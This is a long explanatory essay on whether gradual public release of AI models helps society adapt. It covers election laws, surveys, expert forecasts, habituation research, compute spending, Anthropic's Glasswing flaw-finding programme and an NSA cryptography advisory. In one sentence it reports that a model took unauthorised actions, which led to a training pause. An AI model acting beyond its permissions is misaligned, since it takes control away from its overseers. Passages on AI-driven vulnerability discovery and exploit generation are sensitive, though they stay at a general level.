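American states wrote rules for AI in political advertising before campaigns used it much. Oregon passed a law in 2024 that requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that cover political ads, and most of these laws require a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that there is essentially no federal regulation.

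Spending on AI-made political ads rose sharply during the 2026 midterm campaign. In late May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported at least $19.7 million in spending on known AI-made ads. By early September, its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported just under $80 million for at least 164 ads. Some of that growth may come from more thorough searching. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) reported a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024.

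Of 220 political ads made at least partly with AI that the Wesleyan researchers had found by 11 October, more than 70% did not disclose that, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). The true share may well be higher, because the researchers find ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers and so are most likely to miss realistic videos without one. An undisclosed ad isn't necessarily illegal, since some states don't require disclosure and others require it only for deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did.

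Enforcement has also come too late to help voters. Jonathan Lockwood posted many AI-generated videos while running for Congress in Oregon and lost the Republican primary in May 2026. In July the state was still investigating whether he had broken its disclosure law, and OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, called him a test case for the two-year-old law. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted a fake video in January, with no disclosure, that showed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". Hardly anyone would have mistaken it for real footage, but a labeling law also has to work for convincing videos.

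Oregon's legislators met the timing condition, since their law was in place about two years before AI-made ads became common, but they had no way to get labels onto videos before people voted. The EU has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, and companies that break its rules at least face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines works.

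### What the public noticed

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans almost the same question since 2021: whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
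|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 survey described AI as "computer programs" that learn human tasks, so the first row isn't quite comparable with the others. Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT was released, when perhaps one or two million people worldwide had tried it. Concern had barely changed by then, but it rose 14 points in under eight months and has stayed at about that level for three years, while AI has improved enormously.

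That fits poorly with the idea that the public learns a little more from each release, since Americans seem to have changed their minds only once. The average does hide some movement. Pew Research Center found that concern has kept climbing among adults under 30, and the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew's question also measures concern rather than knowledge. People can learn a lot about what AI does without becoming more worried, and someone who is "more concerned" may not know that a cloned voice could imitate their daughter on the phone, or what to do about it.

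Many of those people had never used a chatbot. In February 2026, 51% of American adults still didn't use one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). At most 49% therefore used ChatGPT. That share had more than doubled since 2023, although Pew had reworded the question, so fewer than a quarter of adults can have used ChatGPT in 2023. Users alone could have produced the 14-point rise in concern only if more than half of them had become more concerned. News coverage and conversation probably caused much of the rise.

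### What AI researchers noticed

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, happened to survey AI researchers shortly before ChatGPT's release and again a year later. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022 and got 738 responses from researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated most of the questions in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals.

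Both surveys asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A separate group answered a similar question about all occupations.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
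| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability that failure to control AI does so | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 69% | 70% |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years closer in about 14 months. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-2 and GPT-3. So even specialists, who already had access to GPT-3, hardly changed their forecasts until the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their views on the danger did not change.

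The exact forecasts are unreliable. Researchers who gave a year for each probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. More strangely, the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" were 70 years apart, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. But the shift toward earlier forecasts holds up despite most of these problems. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 37-year forecast of 2022, and in 2023 researchers from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

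The researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. This could mean the researchers were influenced by a general mood more than they had changed their minds about particular abilities. But most of those tasks already had forecasts within ten years, so they had less room to move.

After seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers realized that AI was moving faster than they had thought, but their forecasts for mathematics were also still far too slow. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Three years later, Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, made with an unreleased version of Claude. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*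 (2026) reports that specialists were divided even in 2025, when a quarter of the experts in another survey gave such a result at least an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### How much was due to public release

Nobody can observe the same years without ChatGPT. Italy's four weeks without official access came closest to a natural experiment, but they were far too short to show whether its schools or courts became less prepared than those in France. Chatbots would probably have arrived even without ChatGPT. Anthropic had already built Claude, so somebody else might have released a similar product within months, in which case OpenAI's launch brought the reaction forward by only those months.

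The case for crediting ChatGPT's release with these responses is strongest where institutions reacted to use by people they were responsible for. New York's schools acted because students had access to the chatbot, and Italy's regulator acted over Italian users' data. Neither would have had much reason to act if the model had only been described in a research paper. The EU is a mixed case because its negotiators were already working on general-purpose AI, but the Parliament's tougher provisions came after it saw millions of people using ChatGPT.

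ChatGPT did less to bring about the election laws. It produced text, while the ads of 2026 relied on video generators, which were released separately. In the surveys, the effect of ChatGPT's release is hard to separate from the effects of what followed in 2023, including GPT-4, rival chatbots from Google and Anthropic, and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. Much of that year's news coverage of AI existed because people were using ChatGPT, so the release may have changed the minds of people who never used it. But if the coverage changed their minds, wide access mattered mainly because it attracted coverage.

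Employment is the area where AI's effects could be learned only through actual use. Payroll records can't show an effect of AI on hiring until employers have AI, and no laboratory test would have revealed a gap that appears only among workers under 26. But some of those workers may have lost their first job in the process.

### Delays beside the pace of releases

The next table compares these delays with the pace of recent releases. The second column contains historical data, and the last two show what would happen if an institution took equally long today, assuming one new model every three months and progress of 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured.

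| Response | Months after ChatGPT | New models in that time | Rise in Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy order | 4 | 1 | 5 points |
| New York lifts its school block | 5.5 | 1 | 6 points |
| New York announces its policy lab | 10 | 3 | 12 points |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 12 | 4 | 14 points |
| AI Act enters into force | 20 | 6 | 23 points |
| First payroll evidence on young workers | 33 | 11 | 39 points |
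| EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 44 | 14 | 51 points |
| EU rules for many high-risk uses apply | 60 | 20 | 70 points |

A quarterly schedule may even overstate the time between releases, since only about two months separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. Only the Italian order and New York's decisions on its block came quickly enough to fit between one model and the one after next. Even the EU's quick political deal would now concern models a year out of date.

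Releasing models in smaller steps can't close this gap. If OpenAI released a slightly better model every month instead of every three months, the EU would still need 44 months, and AI would still gain 51 points in that time. Frequent releases give institutions newer information while they work, which helps a school but does little for a parliament that has already voted.

A rule that takes a long time to make does less harm if it isn't tied to one product. New York's block applied to one website, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models cover any model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ calculations to train, according to guidelines summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The duties therefore extend to models built after the negotiators reached their deal. Such rules let legislators keep up with AI without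 voting on every new model, provided that the regulator has enough staff to notice what has changed.

The delays are also longer if counted from June 2020, when developers first got access to GPT-3. The EU gained its enforcement powers 74 months after that. School districts and election officials had the warning for most of the 29 months before ChatGPT's release and made almost no use of it.

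## Whether frequent releases dull attention and speed up development

Schools and election officials made little use of GPT-3's early release partly because few of them had heard of it. Frequent releases could fail even if everyone hears about them, because each model may seem too similar to the last to call for a response. Releases also bring developers money and competition, which may speed up AI development and leave society less time to adapt.

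### What climate research suggests

Some of the best evidence on how people react to slow change comes from climate research. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared the counts with how far the temperature was from the local 1981–1990 average.

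People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. In cold weeks, a temperature 3°C below the old average drew no extra posts in counties where such cold had occurred for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most. Posts about unusual heat declined even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

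People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but suffered from them no less. To test whether people had learned to cope, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. They then applied the same shifting standard to a projection of severe warming up to 2100, and found that Americans would still experience about one year in four as cooler than they expected.

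*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) tested whether people take a gradual change more seriously when they see it as a series of yes-or-no events. Participants were told about a fictional town. Half saw a graph of its temperatures from 1940 to 2020, and the other half saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs reflected the same slow warming. According to *How to break through climate apathy* (Hewitt, 2025), those who saw temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at an average of 6.6 out of 10, and those who saw the lake rated it at 7.5.

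Across the main experiments, which had 799 participants, the effect was a modest 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Data from real lakeside towns gave similar results, but there the people who saw the lake data also read about the decline of ice skating and ice fishing, which may have influenced them more than the graph did.

A follow-up with 398 people, described in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, suggested a reason. Participants were more likely to see a sudden shift in the yes-or-no data, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The researchers call this shift an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual. They haven't yet tested whether seeing it leads anyone to act.

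The comparison between cold weather and AI is loose, since most people welcome a better chatbot and companies advertise them. If people took five years to get used to AI, they could hardly have been bored with it by 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. But they can compare two models side by side, so their standards may shift much faster. A year after GPT-4's release, Fortune (2024) reported that GPT-4 users already scoffed at GPT-3, and quoted Altman as saying that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with what was coming.

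Moore and colleagues also caution that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires than to changes in average temperature. By the same reasoning, people would probably notice a serious AI accident even if they had already seen many models released. Habituation is more of a problem for harms that grow slowly, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

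OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman had predicted the year before that it would improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but *New Scientist* wrote that the model's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected these reactions and compared them with METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate.

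| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Epoch AI puts the increase in task length at 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (the rounded times in the table give slightly different ratios). The second increase took five months less, so the doubling times were similar, at about 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Altman's prediction was roughly right, at least for programming.

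Some of the tests that seemed to show a slowdown had become too easy. GPT-4 scored 86% on a popular multiple-choice test, up from GPT-3's 44%, so later models could gain at most 14 more points. On a harder set of real programming problems, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. Epoch AI later found that its index of general capability had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. More than a year after that, journalists were asking whether AI progress had stalled.

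Habituation could explain this. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists six models that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including the reasoning models o1 and o3. Rival companies had released strong models too. Wildeford pointed out in *GPT-5* that the new model scored in about the same range as Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on a test of abstract reasoning. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with these recent models saw a small step, and hardly anyone was still comparing it with GPT-4.

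But the launch also went badly for other reasons. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, the new system had bugs, and users couldn't tell which model was answering them. Platformer found GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at coding and writing, but described the user backlash as the largest in OpenAI's history. Many of those users wanted the older GPT-4o back, which is a different complaint from finding the new model dull. Altman had also raised expectations by saying how much GPT-5 scared him.

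A further explanation is that most people never saw the improvement. TIME argued months before GPT-5 came out that AI progress had become "invisible to most people" because it was happening in expert work. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 was beating human specialists. People who never ask such questions can't have got used to the improvement, because they never noticed it in the first place. (The article isn't independent support for Obsolete's view, since the same journalist wrote both.)

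The reaction to GPT-5 is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it. A better test would compare people who had used the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 with people who went straight from one to the other. If habituation were the main cause, the second group should have been far more impressed.

The disappointment quickly reached politicians. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped. Sacks may well have already believed this, and GPT-5 may only have given him an occasion to say it. Dave Kasten, who campaigns for AI safety, didn't think GPT-5 had failed, but he noticed that people in Washington were already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

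### The case for fewer, larger releases

GPT-4 had the opposite effect because it was much better than anything the public had used. Soon after its release, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, began warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research. Obsolete contrasts this with GPT-5 and suggests that gradual release may be "intrinsically flawed" as a safety strategy, because the media and the public now dismiss small improvements.

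Some political science research supports this. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that policy tends to advance in short "windows of opportunity", when the public is paying attention to a problem. If a company releases a slightly better model every few weeks, such a window may never open. Perhaps OpenAI should have withheld o1 and o3 so that the public would see GPT-5 as a large, obvious advance.

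With less frequent releases, people would have seen each new capability later. If a developer improves its models steadily, the average delay before the public sees a new capability is half the time between releases, or six weeks with quarterly releases and six months with yearly ones. Switching from quarterly to yearly releases would therefore add four and a half months to the average delay, slightly more than the shortest gap AISI found between the best closed models and downloadable models with similar hacking ability. If the makers of downloadable models kept up their pace, defenders could lose most of their time to prepare before they knew they needed it.

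The public step would also be four times as large, so a school would have to reconsider homework, exams and teacher training all at once. Attention also doesn't guarantee a good response. New York's schools, for example, paid attention to ChatGPT but responded by blocking the website.

By contrast, Robert Trager told Nolan in 2025 that gradual release works best with frequent, minor changes. That makes sense for people who have to deal with the consequences. If a bank's AI system starts making strange mistakes after a minor update, its staff have only a few changes to investigate. But Trager wasn't persuaded by OpenAI's view that the impact would hardly vary from one system to the next.

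Trager's advice and the climate research conflict because smaller changes are easier both to manage and to ignore. Separating the size of a release from how people hear about it could partly resolve this. Liu and colleagues kept the rate of climate change in their imaginary town the same and changed only the graph. A developer could likewise keep releasing small improvements and announce when its models reach a milestone that people understand, such as completing a full day's work for the first time. People might then mistake a gradual trend for a sudden breakthrough and relax until the next announcement.

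Companies already influence which steps look large by how they name their models. According to Obsolete, OpenAI could have called the reasoning model it announced in December 2024 GPT-5, and the name would probably have seemed more deserved. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later debated internally whether to "turn up the big number" for a new model or keep making small updates under the old name. The name GPT-5 mostly seems to have raised expectations that the model couldn't meet.

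### Attention and practice

Some kinds of adaptation depend on attention. Parliaments pass laws, finance ministries pay for safety institutes and hospital boards replace old computers when enough people care about the same problem at the same time. A large, surprising release helps create that shared concern, even if the people affected never use the model.

Other kinds of adaptation depend on practice. A teacher learns which assignments still work, an accountant learns where a model tends to make mistakes, and Mozilla's engineers learned to run models across a huge amount of code. They improve by using similar tools repeatedly, so frequent small releases suit them well, as long as the old tool doesn't disappear suddenly. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many people lost a tool they had built habits around.

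An institution may need public attention first and practice later. The EU needed the excitement over ChatGPT to get tougher rules through Parliament, and now the staff who enforce them need experience with one model after another.

Practice can also teach people the wrong habits. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman worried that people would stop checking AI's answers as the answers got better. Altman said he was "of two minds" about this, because users seemed to understand that models make things up and that they should check anything important. But mistakes were common then. Someone whose assistant gets one answer in ten wrong will notice a mistake within a day or two, but if it gets one in a thousand wrong, the same person might go months without seeing one and may stop checking.

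Developers can get used to gradual change too. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. It had tested whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and concluded that they "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other downloadable models. *Obsolete* argues that a series of marginal increases could eventually produce a model that can guide someone through every step of starting a pandemic, and that nobody can take back published weights. If each of ten releases were 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last would be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original model, although no single release would have looked alarming. A developer can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed limit rather than with models already available.

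### What followed ChatGPT

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the *New York Times* reported. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February, and the Chinese search company Baidu presented one called Ernie Bot in March. A commenter on a forum post by Akash wrote that Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had just told a Communist Party conference that China should go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. The commenter thought ChatGPT had given people a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI.

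These events came after ChatGPT, but it wasn't the full cause of all of them. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Baidu had been building language models since 2019, and Anthropic had trained its first Claude months before ChatGPT existed. Such models take a long time to build, so those released in early 2023 mostly reflect decisions made before ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably affected what companies did with their models more than which companies had them.

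The effect on investment is easier to believe, because investors could see that tens of millions of people wanted the product. But image generators had already set off a boom in 2022, and Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner for years. Zhu's speech is the weakest evidence, because it comes second-hand and a professor's appeal for money doesn't show that the Chinese government spent any.

Over a longer period, the causal link between public releases and faster development looks stronger. Obsolete credits ChatGPT with essentially creating the generative AI industry, in which companies now release better models at a "near-monthly clip". After GPT-4, competition led companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, which helped adaptation because the public was less far behind for a while. But it also gave every company a reason to train the next model sooner.

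OpenAI had promised to change its plans if its releases were speeding up an unsafe race, and it studied that possibility before releasing GPT-4. According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked expert forecasters what would reduce such acceleration, and their suggestions included delaying the release by another six months.

Acceleration doesn't automatically outweigh the benefit of an early warning. Suppose a release makes people take AI seriously x months earlier than they otherwise would have, and brings a later, dangerous model forward by y months. The time they have to prepare then changes by

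x − y months.

If another company would soon have launched a popular chatbot anyway, ChatGPT's release avoided a delay of only a few months, and a fairly small acceleration in development would have cancelled that out. Nobody has a good estimate of how much releases speed up development. The speedup could be smaller than the delay a release avoids, because product work takes engineers away from research, or larger, because early revenue pays for further research.

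As people get used to releases, each one draws less attention to AI for the amount it speeds up development. GPT-5 may even have reduced attention, since it reassured some policymakers. Yet Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release. If that is right, a release can persuade the public that nothing much is happening and still bring in money for the next model. Releases do also give people practice with AI, which this comparison leaves out.

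### Scott Alexander's criticism

In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even chatbots that harm nobody can do damage because they "burn timeline". They help bring dangerous AI closer, which leaves researchers less time to learn how to control it. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat but keeps pumping oil in the meantime. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but recent progress in AI had moved their forecast to 2031 by the time of the post, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty.

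Alexander himself thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. A bigger problem with using their forecasts as evidence is that a forecast can move either because AI has sped up or because people have learned that it was already closer than they thought. In the second case, ChatGPT gave people a useful warning without shortening the time they had to adapt.

Alexander also complained that OpenAI's plan wasn't really gradual. He said a company that wanted society to adapt would wait until society had fully adapted to one model before releasing the next, but OpenAI was preparing to announce GPT-4 only months after launching ChatGPT. He thought the plan was gradual only in the sense that OpenAI wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

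His alternative would be extremely slow. The EU took 44 months after ChatGPT's launch to gain the power to enforce its rules, so a company that waited for the EU each time would release a model about every four years. It would also have to stop improving its models between releases, or it would build up years of hidden progress. Its competitors would have to wait and stop improving their models too. Still, a company could release models less often than every three months without waiting four years, and OpenAI has never explained how it would know that society had adapted enough for the next model.

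Alexander hadn't asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he tried to reconstruct them. One possible reason was that careful companies should keep their lead now and slow down later, when researchers would have dangerous systems to study. Another was that faster progress now might leave more time between the first frightening accident and a catastrophe. He doubted both. Leads in AI kept disappearing within months, and researchers told him they already had plenty to study. The plan also relied on companies becoming cautious just when AI became most profitable, and on governments responding sensibly.

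He seems to have been right about leads, since Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The point about accidents has held up somewhat better. Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after one of its models took unauthorised actions, but only for several weeks.

### The argument from computing power

One of OpenAI's replies, in its 2023 essay, was that many people at the company considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. They wanted advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They thought an early start would make slow improvement more likely because less unused computing power, known as a compute overhang, would have built up.

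Suppose everyone stopped AI research for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a developer who then resumed with the same budget could immediately use 32 times as much computing power. If research had continued, the developer's computing power would have grown by about 41% a year, and society could have seen the results along the way. Alexander adds that computing power "grows slowly and conspicuously". An AI would have to wait for new data centres to become much more capable, and people would notice the construction.

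*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of the argument, which is that time during the period of rapid change is worth more than time before it, so losing some now to gain some later can be a good trade. That may be true for researchers who need powerful systems to study, but it is much less convincing for adaptation. A security team could do a lot with six extra months and a powerful model, but a parliament that needs four years to act can't make up for two lost years with six extra months later.

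The argument also requires computing power to stay fairly scarce, but OpenAI has worked hard to make it plentiful. In March 2024, Altman told Fridman that computing would be "the currency of the future" and that the world should invest heavily in making more of it. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion. A July presentation raised it to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That month, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gave a lower figure of $750 billion for spending up to 2030, but either would be a large increase in five months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also agreed to secure up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a single site in Ohio, with the first 800 megawatts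 due by 2028.

OpenAI could answer that an overhang consists of unused chips, and that it uses its chips as soon as they arrive. This is a fair point about sudden jumps after a pause, but it doesn't address the other half of the argument, that a shortage of computing would slow AI down once it became dangerous. Chips now used to serve customers could later run thousands of copies of an AI researcher. If somebody finds a much better way to train AI in 2029, the extra data centres will already be there to run it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* itself lists a sudden increase in the money available for computing as one way an overhang could arise.

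OpenAI's spending therefore makes short timelines more likely and a slow takeoff less likely. Its staff may still have been sincere in 2023 and since changed their minds, or concluded that competitors would buy the chips if OpenAI didn't. But OpenAI can't defend fast progress on the grounds that it prevents computing power from building up while buying computing power this quickly.

The spending could undermine OpenAI's newer proposal for an international body that can slow the most advanced AI development. A ban on large training runs creates an overhang if companies keep building data centres while it lasts. When the ban ends, they could use all the new capacity at once, and the public might face the sudden jump in AI capabilities that gradual release was supposed to prevent.

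## What limited access and published findings can do instead

A developer can warn people about a powerful model without releasing it to the public. It can give security teams access to the model, let government experts test it, or publish something the model has discovered. All of these keep the model away from criminals. But the warning reaches fewer people, and most of them learn only what the developer or the government decides to tell them.

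### Lending a model to defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from general release because it expected attackers to exploit it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations were to get access, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was contributing up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough*, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD.

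By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners had the model for two months before the public got something similar. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) describes as belonging to the same class. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 came with guardrails against misuse, while Anthropic kept its counterpart, Mythos 5, for selected users. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that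 no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level hacking ability to everyone. The guardrails on Fable 5 may therefore block some legitimate security work, in which case a small company's security team still couldn't do everything a Glasswing partner could.

For defenders, getting capable models before attackers do matters more than getting them before the public does. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Others caught up sooner on at least one task. GLM-5.3, the downloadable Chinese model that turned Firefox patches into working attacks, came out about five months after Glasswing began.

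### Thousands of flaws and few confirmed fixes

A five-month head start helps only if people can repair the flaws in that time. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models find. The September figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from Garrity's next count, reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers are the people who look after a piece of software, often as volunteers.

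| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 | 193 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 247 | 2,073 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months, the total number of findings grew by almost 12,000 and the number of confirmed fixes by 15. About 4% of the roughly 5,100 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November had a confirmed fix.

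The ledger almost certainly omits some repairs. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, twice as many as the ledger, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. The ledger also seems to leave out many of the fixes companies made to their own products, since Mozilla alone fixed 423 security bugs in April. But Mozilla has paid engineers who could steer the model and check its results, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

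Many of the reports those volunteers received weren't worth their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, got 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Claude's severity ratings made it harder to decide which reports to handle first. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

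Anthropic had a similar problem. In October it said that its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It had already identified checking and patching as the bottleneck in June, so credits for running the model mostly paid for finding flaws, which was no longer the bottleneck. Its later measures addressed the problem more directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published in August, announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In the autumn Anthropic also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. Garrity objects that this moves the work onto the people Glasswing was meant to help.

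The delay is dangerous because other people can find the same flaws. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers found those flaws independently, criminals with a good enough model could too.

Glasswing gave access to chosen organisations, but a developer can instead check individual customers and allow them specific kinds of work. Anthropic hopes to reach many more defenders this way through its Cyber Verification Program. It has also put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches, so customers can use the model's skill at finding flaws for that purpose. The US government had asked OpenAI to approve customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. Any customers approved this way would have had only about two weeks before the company's next general release, a much shorter head start than Glasswing's partners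 had.

### What governments can pass on

Government testers can learn about a model before almost anyone else. The voluntary American scheme gives officials a month or less, in which they could use simulated attacks like those of Britain's AISI to learn how well a model hacks. Those tests would not show them how pupils will use the model or which jobs employers will stop filling.

The testers then have to decide what to tell everyone else. A precise warning may show attackers where to look, while a vague one may leave defenders unsure what to fix. The US government faced this choice in December 2026, although the discoveries came from the developers' own tests rather than official ones.

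Most websites protect their traffic with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, so governments and companies have been moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the older systems while testing unreleased models, as they explained in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

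On 2 December the NSA, the American intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other government offices warned publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, it told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that many websites use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

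The officials didn't name the weak methods, so experts tried to work them out. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the new guidance with the agency's usual advice and concluded that the most common elliptic curves, which use 256-bit numbers, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

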